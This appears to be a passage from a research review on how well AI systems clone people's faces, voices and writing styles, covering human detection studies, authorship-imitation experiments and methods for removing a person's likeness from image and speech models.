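The same calculation applies to voice clips. The calculation describes only how well the system can summarize a person, and the generator still has to turn that summary into a picture or a voice. Some systems also use more information from the sample than an average embedding contains. Ten nearly identical selfies would add much less than ten varied photos.

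### Can people spot a generated celebrity?

In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) describe four experiments with pictures made by ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E. In the first experiment, they supplied photos of ordinary people and asked for pictures of invented people with similar characteristics. In the other three, they supplied a photo of each of 100 celebrities, without the name, and asked for a new picture of that person in a different pose. They then adjusted the color, brightness and blur of the generated pictures to match the real photos.

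Between 110 and 127 people took part in each experiment. The detection rates in the table are estimates from the researchers' statistical model.

| Experiment | Overall accuracy | Chance | AI pictures detected | Detected by least and most familiar viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 43% | 50% | 20% | – |
| Celebrities | 52% | 50% | 32% | 34% and 29% |
| Celebrities beside two labeled real photos | 58% | 50% | 56% | 55% and 57% |
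| Find the fake, if any, among three unlabeled pictures | 41% | 25% | 26% | 22% and 31% |

In the second experiment, people who knew a celebrity's face well were much better at recognizing real photos as real (79%, compared with 59% for the least familiar viewers). They were no better at catching fakes, and probably slightly worse. Labeled photos helped more than familiarity did. In the last experiment, familiarity did help people find the fake, but even the most familiar viewers missed it about two times in three.

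These results are limited as evidence about cloning because the participants judged whether a picture was real, not whether it was a good likeness, and the celebrity's name was on the screen. Someone who thought "that's a bad picture of Paul Rudd" could still have answered "real photo".

It is also unclear how much of the likeness came from the supplied photo. ChatGPT sometimes refused to depict a particular celebrity even when it wasn't given the name, so it evidently recognized some of them. Kramer and colleagues suspect that it copies famous faces better because its training data included more pictures of them. If so, the results reflect both the supplied photo and what the model had memorized about the person's face, and they may overstate how well the tool would have copied a private citizen. However, the generated pictures date from 2025 or earlier, and newer systems such as GPT-Image-2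 may copy unfamiliar faces better.

### Can people spot a cloned voice?

Studies of voices come closer to testing likeness. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used ElevenLabs' commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people who had recorded themselves for a research collection. About 300 listeners judged whether the two clips in a pair came from the same person, without knowing that some clips were AI-generated.

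When comparing a real clip with a clone of the same person, the typical listener answered "same person" 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for real clips of two people with similar voices. Listeners could usually tell similar voices apart, so the 83% figure shows that the clones were convincing as copies of particular people. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, and did better with longer clips.

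Lavan and colleagues cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each. Listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real recordings 62%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the same real recordings appeared beside less convincing AI voices, listeners called them human 81% of the time, so these percentages depend heavily on what else listeners hear.

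The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which may have made real speech sound less natural. The recordings of real speakers also came from an existing public collection that ElevenLabs might have used in training. Prior training on the speakers' voices is less likely to have affected Barrington and colleagues' results, because their speakers had made new recordings for research.

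Averages again hide variation between people. Some of Lavan and colleagues' clones sounded much less real than the original speaker, while others sounded more real. Each voice had only one short clip, so these differences may reflect the clips more than the speakers.

All these listeners were strangers to the speakers. *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* studied pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of them rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and 47 strangers rated the same voices. Strangers tended to find the clones more trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings. People who knew the speaker rated the clones lower than the recordings or about the same, and gave higher ratings to clones they thought were closer to the original.

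Familiar listeners therefore seem to notice how accurate a clone is. Familiarity had only a small effect in Kramer and colleagues' experiments, but the comparison is loose because knowing a friend's voice is different from knowing an actor's face, and rating a voice as less trustworthy is not the same as detecting a fake.

### Are unusual faces harder to fake?

People generally recognize distinctive faces more easily than typical ones. This could make an unusual person harder to imitate, since friends would notice a wrong feature, or easier, since a rough copy with the right features would be enough to bring that person to mind.

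Generated faces tend to be typical. The Australian National University's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a test in which 125 people judged real and AI-generated faces. The most advanced generated faces were unusually average, symmetrical and well proportioned. Those faces were of invented people, but a generator copying a real person from a photo might have a weaker form of the same tendency.

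Suppose a cloning model moves every face a tenth of the way toward the average face. The copy of a distinctive face 10 units from the average would be off by 1 unit, and the copy of a typical face 4 units from the average would be off by only 0.4. But the distinctive person's closest lookalike might be 6 units away, and the typical person's only 1. The distinctive copy would then be easier to identify despite its larger error. The person's sister might recognize it at once and still feel that something was wrong with it.

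Whether she would reject the picture depends on how people treat such errors in faces they know. Kramer and colleagues cite some studies finding that viewers notice even small changes to familiar faces, and others suggesting that familiarity makes people more tolerant because they have seen the person look many different ways. In the dysphonia study, clones of disordered voices were easier to detect. This weakly supports the idea that unusual people are harder to fake, but the listeners weren't judging people they knew.

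Kramer and colleagues have published their raw data and generated pictures, so researchers could ask new participants to rate how distinctive each of the 100 celebrities looks and check whether fakes of the more distinctive faces fooled fewer of the people who knew those celebrities well. Testing this for private citizens would require their friends and relatives as judges.

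## Tests of imitating an individual's writing

Speech systems can clone a stranger's voice from a few seconds of audio, but language models do much worse at imitating a stranger's writing from a few pages. Patel, Andrews and Callison-Burch (2022) note in *Low-Resource Authorship Style Transfer* that older imitation methods often needed more than 100,000 words by the target, which limited them to published authors, politicians and other well-known people. They tried to imitate Reddit users instead, using only 16 posts (about 500 words) from each. A chatbot user can now paste in far more than that, and recent studies measure how close the imitations come and which writers are easiest to imitate.

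### One hundred Amazon reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara tested the method an impostor with no technical skill would probably use. From 2,144 Amazon reviewers who had each written at least six reviews, they picked the 100 whose reviews were most alike. They split six reviews by each person, about 700 words apiece, into two groups of three. They then gave six language models one group at a time and asked each model to write a new review of a type of product that the samples didn't cover.

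A short prompt asked for little more than that. A longer one told the model to match the person's sentence rhythm, vocabulary, level of detail and tone without copying any phrases. The six models wrote 2,400 reviews, using two groups of samples and two prompts for each person. An imitation passed if its distance from the samples was below the same-author threshold of 0.265.

In the table, a positive correlation means that writers with more of the property got closer imitations. The last column counts sentences that exactly match a sentence in the samples.

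| Model | Passed, short / long prompt | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with distinctiveness | Copied sentences, short / long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% / 36% | 0.66 | 0.14 | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% / 3% | 0.51 | 0.12 | 11 / 17 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0 / 0 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 13 / 1 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0 / 0 | 0.39 | −0.13 | 2 / 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% / 0 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 38 / 2 |
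| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0 / 0 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 34 / 47 |

Most of the imitations were less like the target person's writing than a random stranger's review would usually be. Reviews by two different people are 0.371 apart on average, and the imitations by both GPT models, Grok and DeepSeek were farther than that from the person they were meant to copy.

The models' own style seems to be a large part of the problem. When Gupta and Ishihara mapped all the texts by style, most models' reviews formed clusters separate from the human ones. A simple classifier using only word frequencies identified whether a review came from a human or one of the six models, and which model, with 87% accuracy. It was least accurate on Gemini's reviews, which it often misclassified as human.

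The threshold was also generous for these reviewers, because their own reviews were only 0.131 apart on average and an imitation could pass at twice that distance. Gupta and Ishihara ran the tests in December 2025 and January 2026, and newer models may do better.

### Consistency and distinctiveness

A writer's consistency predicted how closely five of the six models imitated them, and the correlation for the sixth, DeepSeek, narrowly missed statistical significance. The correlations compare rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that the writers ranked in the same order for consistency and for closeness of imitation. A likely explanation is that when a writer's samples differ a lot, they don't show which habits matter.

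Part of the correlation may come from how the researchers measured the two variables. Gupta and Ishihara warn that two measures taken from the same embeddings can be related by construction. Suppose two imitations are equally good, each with a similarity of 0.7 to its target's average embedding. If the score is the average distance to the target's three samples, it is about 0.322 for the most consistent of the 100 writers and 0.336 for the least consistent, because the second writer's samples are more spread out. Whether a gap of 0.014 matters depends on how much the scores varied between writers. The researchers used separate measures to check for similarity of topic, but not for consistency.

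Choosing the 100 most consistent writers also narrowed the range of consistency. The average distance between a writer's six reviews ran only from 0.093 to 0.150, while two reviews by a typical person in the larger pool were 0.197 apart. The results therefore don't cover people who write very differently from one day to the next. A narrow range usually weakens a correlation, so consistency could matter more among ordinary people than it did here. The pass rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary people, since these writers should have been the easiest to copy.

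Distinctiveness didn't predict success in any model, and the sign of the correlation varied. Measuring it against the five nearest other writers instead of the nearest one gave much the same result. But with 100 writers, a study like this can't rule out a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction. The measure also compared each writer only with the other 99, so someone who looked unusual in this group might have had many close matches among the 2,144. The effect of distinctiveness is still uncertain for writing, as it is for faces, but a strong effect is unlikely in this kind of test.

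Gupta and Ishihara conclude that varying one's style should help people avoid imitation more than making it blander. This follows from their correlations, but they didn't test it.

### Emails, news, forums and blogs

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on four kinds of writing other than product reviews. The models had to imitate 400 people: 150 who wrote emails at the energy company Enron, 50 journalists, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. GPT-4.1 first summarized a real text by each person. The model being tested then received the summary, along with five other texts by the same person, and had to write the text again in that person's style. As a comparison, four of the six models also wrote from the summary alone.

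An attribution model ranked everyone who had written that kind of text by how likely they were to have written the generated text, and the table shows how often the imitated author was in the top five. A verification model predicted whether the generated text and the real one had the same author. The figures are averages over the four models that wrote both with and without samples.

| Kind of text | Right author in top five, no samples | With five samples | Real texts | Judged same author, no samples | With five samples |
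|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86% | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| Email | 28% | 60% | 80% | 85% | 96% |
| Forum posts | 19% | 30% | 90% | 53% | 61% |
| Blogs | 18% | 40% | 96% | 9% | 19% |

The high news scores are weak evidence that models can imitate a journalist's style, because the verification model also accepted 94% of the articles written by a model that had seen only a summary and no samples of the journalist's writing. Wang, Tripto and colleagues say the high attribution scores come from subject matter, since each journalist tends to cover different topics. Anyone who writes about one narrow subject could therefore be easy to imitate by this measure.

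A fairer comparison is the share of the gap between no samples and real texts that the five samples closed. On the top-five measure, this was about 61% for email, 44% for news, 29% for blogs and 15% for forum posts, though the news figure is rough because the gap was only nine points. These results support the researchers' conclusion that structured, formal writing is easier to imitate than casual writing. The researchers suggest that people vary more in how they write informally. That would fit Gupta and Ishihara's result on consistency, but the researchers didn't measure each person's consistency.

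Going from two to ten samples barely changed the scores, and choosing samples on the same topic as the new text worsened them. For email, the top-five rate fell from 69% to 36%. The researchers think that samples from a narrow range of topics hide the habits a person keeps across topics. If so, an imitator needs a writer whose style is consistent across topics, and picking samples that happen to be similar won't help as much.

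More elaborate instructions don't seem to help much either. In Gupta and Ishihara's test, the longer prompt made a small difference for most models and made Grok clearly worse. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that several ways of prompting gave similar results and established forensic methods still rejected most of the imitations. Attacks designed to fool verification systems may do better. Gupta and Ishihara cite Alperin and colleagues, whose attacks of this kind succeeded up to 78% of the time.

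### Fifty acclaimed authors, judged by readers

An imitation that fails an automatic test may still fool a person. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used human judges in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They chose 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programs, to imitate them in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a summary of the passage to write.

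For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passage used in the test. Readers then saw the author's real passage beside a human imitation and an AI imitation, and chose the imitation closer in style without knowing which was the AI's. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. Another 516 readers had college degrees but no special training.

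The paper reports the choices as odds ratios. If readers choose the AI text with probability *p*, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human text are (1 − p) / p. The odds ratio is

[p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = (p / (1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means that readers chose both equally often. Because the ratio is the square of the odds, a ratio of 8 means that readers chose the AI text about 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine.

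| Readers | Prompted: odds ratio | AI text chosen | Fine-tuned: odds ratio | AI text chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The experts rejected most of the prompted imitations and preferred most of the fine-tuned ones. Sampling error is unlikely to explain either result, since the 95% intervals for the share they preferred are 22–35% for prompted imitations and 68–79% for fine-tuned ones. General readers saw no difference in style between the prompted imitations and the human ones. They also rarely agreed with each other, so many may not have noticed the features the experts were judging.

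These percentages come from comparing two imitations, so they don't show that readers would mistake the AI text for the author's own work. Chakrabarty and colleagues had a good reason not to test that, since readers might have recognized the original or looked it up.

Fine-tuning may have helped partly by removing the model's habits. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and experts were less likely to choose prompted texts with higher AI-detection scores. Clichés explained part of this link between scores and choices before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterward. Removing the model's habits is hard to separate from learning an author's style, because a text with fewer clichés is closer to almost any acclaimed author's writing.

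The two conditions differed in other ways too. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), which describes the same experiment, reports that fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as the prompts. The team also had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages. The reversal shows the combined effect of fine-tuning, the additional text and the corrections, but not which of them caused it.

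### How much text fine-tuning needs

With fine-tuning, the AI text won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors in the study, with a median win rate of 83%. Its success had almost no relation to how much the author had written, although that amount varied widely. Tony Tulathimutte had published two books, while the training set included 22 by Haruki Murakami.

That result is weaker than it seems because each author's score came from a single AI passage, so luck with that passage could easily hide a modest effect. The team also trained once on the books of four authors with large bodies of work (Atwood, Ishiguro, Rushdie and Murakami) and three times on everyone else's, which partly evened out the amount of training. And two books is still far more text than most people ever publish.

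Performance was much better with books than with the short samples in the study of everyday writers, but it stayed about the same between two and ten samples, and between two books and 22. More text may start to help somewhere between a few thousand words and a hundred thousand. It's also possible that fine-tuning itself made the difference and would have worked with much less text. To find out, researchers would have to fine-tune on increasing amounts of one person's writing, preferably someone whose work the model had never seen.

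### Copied phrases and learned style

Gemini copied about three and a half sentences per imitation from the Amazon reviewers, and it reused others with small changes. One reviewer had written that convincing Fitbit to implement something was the hard part, and Gemini replaced "fitbit" with "the developers". Telling Gemini not to copy made little difference, but the same instruction cut Grok's exact matches from 38 to 2.

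The two halves of the reviewers' own work had 58 exact matches, so a perfect imitation would also reuse a few favorite phrases. Every model except Gemini had fewer matches than that, and Gemini had far more. Gemini's imitations were also closer when the new review shared more words with the samples, which didn't help any other model. Reusing old sentences is of limited help in writing a new message on a new subject.

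Fine-tuning raises the same question, since a model can learn an author's passages along with the style. Chakrabarty and colleagues found little word-for-word overlap in the passages they tested. In *EDITORS Know Your Style!*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce copying while keeping the style. They used books by 30 authors from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books.

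Their method starts by having a language model restate each passage in plain, neutral sentences. A small add-on to the main model then trains on these restatements, which contain the author's subject matter but not the style. From its weights, the researchers work out which directions in the model's internal numbers matter most for content. They collect these directions in a matrix *V* and remove them from each internal state *x*:

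x′ = x − V Vᵀ x

A new add-on then trains on the author's real text using only what is left. In the table, the style score reflects how often six attribution models identified the intended author, and the overlap score measures how many short runs of words the output shares with the author's training texts. All scores are out of 100.

| Method | Style | Keeps to the requested content | Overlap with the author's texts |
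|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with a prompt | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| Content directions removed | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |
| Same, but after a warm-up on the real texts | 54.1 | 39.2 | 45.6 |

The last two rows use the same method, except that in one the add-on first trained briefly on the author's real passages. That warm-up raised the overlap by 18 points but barely changed the style score. So at least some of what makes a text recognizable as an author's doesn't depend on repeating the author's phrases.

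The study gives no overlap score for two texts by the same author, so it's unclear whether 27.4 is still too high. Four of the six attribution models were built with the method under test, although all six ranked the competing methods in the same order. Wang, Lau and colleagues add that they had no collection in which several authors wrote about the same content, which would have given a cleaner separation.

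*A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models that were each trained on the works of a single classic author and tested on texts left out of training. In every run, the model trained on an author predicted that author's unseen text better than the other models did. This was true even for L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote Oz books and whose models predicted each other's work relatively well. Shared characters and places can't explain why each model still did best on its own author. Predicting a style is easier than producing it, so these results show only that the texts contain learnable information about each author's style.

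### Imitation from a name alone

None of these experiments shows whether a model imitates famous writers better than obscure ones from the name alone. Wang, Tripto and colleagues did not give their models the writers' names. Chakrabarty and colleagues did, but their models also had either 20 excerpts in the prompt or extra training on the author's books. No published study seems to compare well-known and little-known writers by name and also estimate how much of each one's work was in the training data. The link between frequency and imitation is therefore untested for writing, whereas Verma and colleagues have estimated how many images a model needs to imitate a face or an art style.

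A writer's fame probably affects how well a model can imitate them, but it is hard to guess how. Training data contains a famous novelist's work along with reviews, parodies and essays about the style, and a model might draw on those as much as on the novels. Its imitation could then be a caricature that readers recognize at once but an authorship verification system rejects.

The nearest evidence is about copying text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned language models reproduced more of a book word for word if it was more popular with readers (a correlation of 0.70). It concludes that fine-tuning can bring back text the model memorized in its original training. Popularity is only a proxy for how often a book appears in the training data, and a model that can reproduce a novel may still fail to write a new page in the same style.

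The results on acclaimed authors may not fully apply to other people. GPT-4o had probably trained on many of those authors' books before it was fine-tuned, so fine-tuning may have built on what it had already learned. The same procedure might produce a weaker imitation of an unknown writer with two unpublished novels.

Researchers could test what a writer's name alone produces by using an open model whose training text they can search. They would count how much of each writer's work is in that text, prompt the model for new passages on set topics, and compare these with the writer's real work from outside the training text. Made-up names would show how much of the apparent style the model invents from the name itself, as "Jolie Fuster" does for faces.

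## Experiments in removing a person from a model

Experiments with planted data add material about a person and check what the model learns from it, whereas unlearning experiments try to remove the person from a trained model. What the model can still reproduce after the attempted removal is evidence of what it was relying on. If a developer deletes all of someone's recordings and a retrained model still copies their voice, the copy didn't depend on those recordings.

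*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two goals that people often confuse under the name "unlearning". Removal takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, whatever the weights contain. A developer can achieve either without the other.

### Retraining without the person

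The surest way to remove someone's data is to delete it from the collection and train a new model from scratch. Nobody can find and delete one photo's contribution to a trained model's weights the way they could delete a database record. But retraining takes a lot of computing time. *TRACE* (2025) puts it at more than 150,000 GPU hours for Stable Diffusion, or about 17 years on a single GPU.

The developer also has to decide which pictures to delete. Beth's portraits are an easy choice, but she may also appear in her relatives' family photos and in the background of strangers' snapshots. If those pictures stay in the training data, the model may still be able to reproduce her likeness. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licenses. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but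 it included people's own photos of the character, and the model could still draw a close likeness.

### Editing what a name leads to

Most methods for image models change the finished weights instead. An early one, ESD, needs only the person's name, and *ACE* (2025) describes how it fine-tunes the model on the model's own predictions. In effect, it reverses the guidance formula that gives names so much influence. When the prompt contains the name, the network learns to output

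new prediction = old prediction without the name − η × (old prediction with the name − old prediction without it)

where η sets the strength. The minus sign pushes the picture away from the person's face. UCE, another method, needs no training and directly calculates new values for the weights that carry text into the image network. MACE trains a small add-on for each person and then merges the add-ons.

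Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, change only the text encoder. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain the unwanted concept, and train the encoder until a second network can't tell the two kinds apart. Applied to a person, their guarantee is

chance of the face when prompts name the person ≤ chance of the face when they don't + D

where D is the largest difference that any test from a broad family can find between the two kinds of encoded prompt. If no test can tell them apart, D is 0 and the name has no effect. The guarantee covers only the kinds of prompts in the two sets. The image network also stays frozen throughout, so if it had learned Jodie Foster's face, the face is still in its weights. Only the route from her name has changed.

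Other methods leave the weights unchanged and intervene each time someone uses the model. These include the filters in commercial systems and methods that steer the network's activations away from the person. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) presents a steering method that alters the encoded prompt before the image network receives it.

### Removing up to 100 celebrities

*Semantic Surgery* uses a test that several research groups share. It has 200 celebrities, and the aim is to remove up to 100 of them from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while keeping the other 100. A celebrity-recognition program then tries to name the face in each picture. *SELECT* (2025), which uses the same kind of test, gives the formula for the combined score:

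score = 2 / (1/(1 − E) + 1/R)

where E is the share of pictures in which the program still recognizes a removed celebrity, and R is the share in which it recognizes one who should remain.

With all 100 celebrities removed, *Semantic Surgery* reports an E of about 0.5% and an R of 93.6%, for a score of 0.965. General image quality barely changed. FID, a measure of how much two sets of images differ (lower is closer), rose from 14.06 to 14.45.

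Older methods scored lower at this scale, with MACE at 0.892, UCE at 0.554 and Receler at 0.441. If UCE had removed all 100 people perfectly, its score would mean that the program recognized the remaining people in only 38% of their pictures. UCE's image quality also fell sharply once it removed ten or more people.

These results come from the developers of the winning method. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) warn in *eval-unlearn* that research groups test their methods under such different conditions that fair comparison is difficult. The score also counts a picture with no recognizable face as a successful removal, so a low E doesn't show whether the model drew somebody else or nothing usable.

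*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports a test that removed 50 celebrities at once. One older method couldn't handle that many, and two others seriously damaged image quality. MACE and a method called CPE preserved the remaining celebrities well, which the paper attributes to training on the same kind of subject. People left out of that training may not be preserved as well.

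### Damage to similar people

Removing one person usually has little effect on ordinary pictures. *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares eight methods on three celebrities, including Elon Musk and Taylor Swift. FID was 13.20 before removal. Seven of the methods left it between 12.95 and 14.37, and the other raised it above 23. But the test uses captions that describe everyday scenes, so it could easily miss damage to faces that resemble Swift's.

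Tests on other celebrities do show such damage. Removal with one version of ESD practically stopped the model from drawing celebrities at all. A detector recognized the celebrities who had not been removed only 0.5% of the time, according to *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026).

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) argues that removing one person from a model alters pictures of others because all identities share a general face structure. When an older method removed Bruce Lee, pictures of Tom Cruise changed the most (an FID of 13.1), followed by Marilyn Monroe (6.7), Anne Hathaway (6.4) and Melania Trump (5.1). A new method that tries to preserve the shared structure reduced Cruise's figure to 5.9, still the highest of the four. Cruise is the only man among them, which fits the idea that removal does more harm to similar people, but four people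 are too few to establish this.

The choice of replacement also affects the results. *SELECT* picks a separate replacement for each celebrity, whereas other methods use the general phrase "a person". This raised the combined score from 82.0 to 88.0 (out of 100) with one editing method. With MACE, it lowered the score from 87.3 to 86.3, because removal was stronger but the model reproduced other celebrities less well.

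For a harder test, *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (2026) uses 30 people with unusually close lookalikes, drawn from the most confusable 0.5% of a pool of 5,956. The model, Arc2Face, draws a person from a face embedding, so the test concerns reproduction from a sample. For each person, the test checks three lookalikes and three people chosen at random. The paper warns against redirecting a removed person to their nearest lookalike because the replacement could still pass for that person, even though this choice may seem the least disruptive.

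*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) tests prompts that name two celebrities, one to remove and one to keep. It finds that most methods either alter the whole image or fail to remove the target.

### Is the face really gone?

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that models can again generate celebrities who had been removed from them, at rates that vary widely between removal methods. When this happens, the weights must have kept much of what the model had learned about the person, and the edit only blocked the usual way of reaching it. A prompt that fails to produce someone's face is therefore weak evidence that the model can no longer generate it.

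The NAMESAKES test could provide another check, since a model that has forgotten a name should treat it like "Jolie Fuster". But if an edit maps a name to one fixed replacement face, the pictures will resemble each other, as if the model still knew the person.

For models that copy a person from a photo, the test of removal has to use photos that played no part in the removal. Otherwise the model may have learned to reject only those photos and still copy the person from any other photo. *IREU* (2026) therefore scores portraits against unseen photos of the same person. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about images. Its benchmark has 60 invented people, each with five additional views of the face that vary in pose, lighting and clothing.

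Invented people give researchers control, but they may make removal look too easy. A model has to learn them through fine-tuning, and *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) finds that under unlearning, models lose knowledge from fine-tuning much faster than knowledge from the original training. Success with 60 invented people is therefore weak evidence that a method can remove a celebrity whom the model learned from the web.

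### Removing a voice

The clearest retraining experiment is in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, which uses VoiceBox, a system that clones a voice from a three-second clip. The researchers trained it on about 50,000 hours of English speech from roughly 7,000 people, chose ten of those people at random, and tried several ways of removing them. In the table, "other speakers" are people who were never in the training data.

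| Version of the model | Similarity, ten removed speakers | Similarity, other speakers | Words wrong, removed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Training reversed on their speech | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Pushed away from its original output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Sample-guided unlearning | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
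| Teacher-guided unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

With the same scoring model, pairs of real recordings averaged 0.66 when they came from the same person and 0.09 when they came from different people. The retrained model's copies of the ten speakers scored 0.687, so they were as close to the sample as another real recording of the same person would usually be.

Retraining the model without the ten speakers lowered their score by only 0.021. Part of that drop may be chance, since the score for speakers who were never in the training data also fell, by 0.006. The original model copied the ten better than those other speakers by 0.059, and the retrained model still did so by 0.044. Most of the ten speakers' advantage must have come from something other than training on their voices, perhaps clearer recordings.

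Teacher-guided unlearning, the paper's main method, relies on VoiceBox speaking in a random voice when it gets text without a clip. The researchers had the original model produce such speech and trained a copy to give the same output whenever it received a clip of one of the ten people to be removed. For everyone else, the copy continued its normal training. The researchers chose random voices because a fixed substitute might be traced to the person it replaced. The unlearning took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model.

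The score of 0.169 is within the usual range for two different people. Twenty-five listeners agreed, rating copies of the removed speakers 1.28 out of 5 for similarity, down from 4.44. One simpler method also produced a low score, but mostly because the model had learned to produce noise, with nearly half the words wrong.

The teacher-guided model reproduced voices similar to a removed speaker's almost as well as the original model did. On clips with a similarity above 0.40 to a removed speaker's, it scored 0.622, compared with 0.637 for the original. The other three methods that lowered similarity to the removed speakers reduced this score by at least 0.226. Removing ten speakers did no more damage than removing one.

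Lee, Shin and Lee had much less success when they rebuilt the teacher-guided method on F5-TTS, a different speech model, for *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026). Similarity fell from 0.657 to 0.510 for the speakers they wanted to remove, but also from 0.678 to 0.549 for everyone else. The original result may therefore depend on VoiceBox or on details of the training.

Removal also becomes harder with more people. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) removed 1, 15 or 100 speakers from a third system, StyleTTS2. They measured how well similarity scores separated removed speakers from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among methods that changed the model's weights, the best scores were 0.95 for one speaker, 0.77 for 15 and 0.64 for 100. With 100 voices to avoid, moving a generated voice away from one can bring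 it closer to another.

### Steering away from a voice

Lee and colleagues' own method, TruS, needs no training. It compares the internal state that a person's clip produces in F5-TTS with the average state for 30 other speakers. The difference, scaled to length 1, gives a direction *s* that represents what is particular to that person. As the model generates speech, TruS changes its internal state *x* to

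x′ = x − α (x · s) s

where x · s measures how far the state points in the person's direction. With α = 1, the formula would remove that part completely. Lee and colleagues use 1.2, which goes slightly past zero. They apply the change only at layers and steps where the person's state is relatively unlike the average.

TruS reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten speakers from the training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten speakers who weren't in it. The drop was 0.180 in both groups, so TruS worked equally well whether or not the model had trained on the person. Lee and colleagues say earlier methods can't handle people absent from training, but *Do Not Mimic My Voice* reports a drop from 0.678 to 0.186 for such people.

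It is hard to say whether a score of 0.48 is low enough to protect anyone. *TruS* and *Do Not Mimic My Voice* use different scoring models, so 0.48 can't be compared with the averages of 0.66 and 0.09, and Lee and colleagues give no equivalent figures for real recordings. They also didn't ask listeners whether the altered voices still sounded like the original speakers.

TruS leaves other speakers' scores unchanged only because it switches on just for people who have opted out. It therefore has to recognize those people from the user's clip, and the experiments don't measure how often it would miss one of them or mistake someone else for one.

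Lertpetchpun and colleagues' results suggest that this step could cause serious problems. They tested a filter that replaced the user's clip if its similarity to any recording of a protected speaker exceeded 0.86, the recognition model's default threshold. With one protected speaker, the output's similarity to the original clip fell from 0.88 to 0.63 for that speaker and from 0.87 to 0.63 for everyone else, apparently because the filter had replaced almost everybody's voice. When the researchers specified for the filter who was protected, the similarity for other speakers stayed at 0.87.

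### Are frequent people harder to remove?

The best evidence on frequency comes from language models. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies. One group's biographies appeared ten times as often as the rest, in varied wordings. By the end of training, the models answered questions about both groups roughly equally well.

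The researchers then trained the models to stop answering questions about particular facts, such as a person's employer. In the smallest model, scores on the employer questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when the model had to continue a partial biography, it scored about 20 percentage points higher on the people it had seen more often. It still retained facts about them that it no longer gave when asked directly.

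Larger models retained more of the biographies but failed the questions just as badly. Models that were instead taught to answer "I don't know" learned to decline the questions but forgot almost nothing, and their biography score never fell below 98% for either group.

Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in OLMo-7B, a language model with public training data. Facts such as a country's capital or a book's author were harder to remove if they were common in that data. Common and rare facts differ in other ways too, so the invented biographies are better evidence that frequency is the cause.

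Results for voices are mixed. Lertpetchpun and colleagues found speakers from the training data slightly harder to remove than speakers from outside it. The best separation was 0.95 for training speakers and 0.99 for outside speakers when removing one person, and 0.77 and 0.81 when removing fifteen. TruS showed no such difference. Each study took its two groups from different collections of recordings, and neither varied how much of each person's speech the model was trained on.

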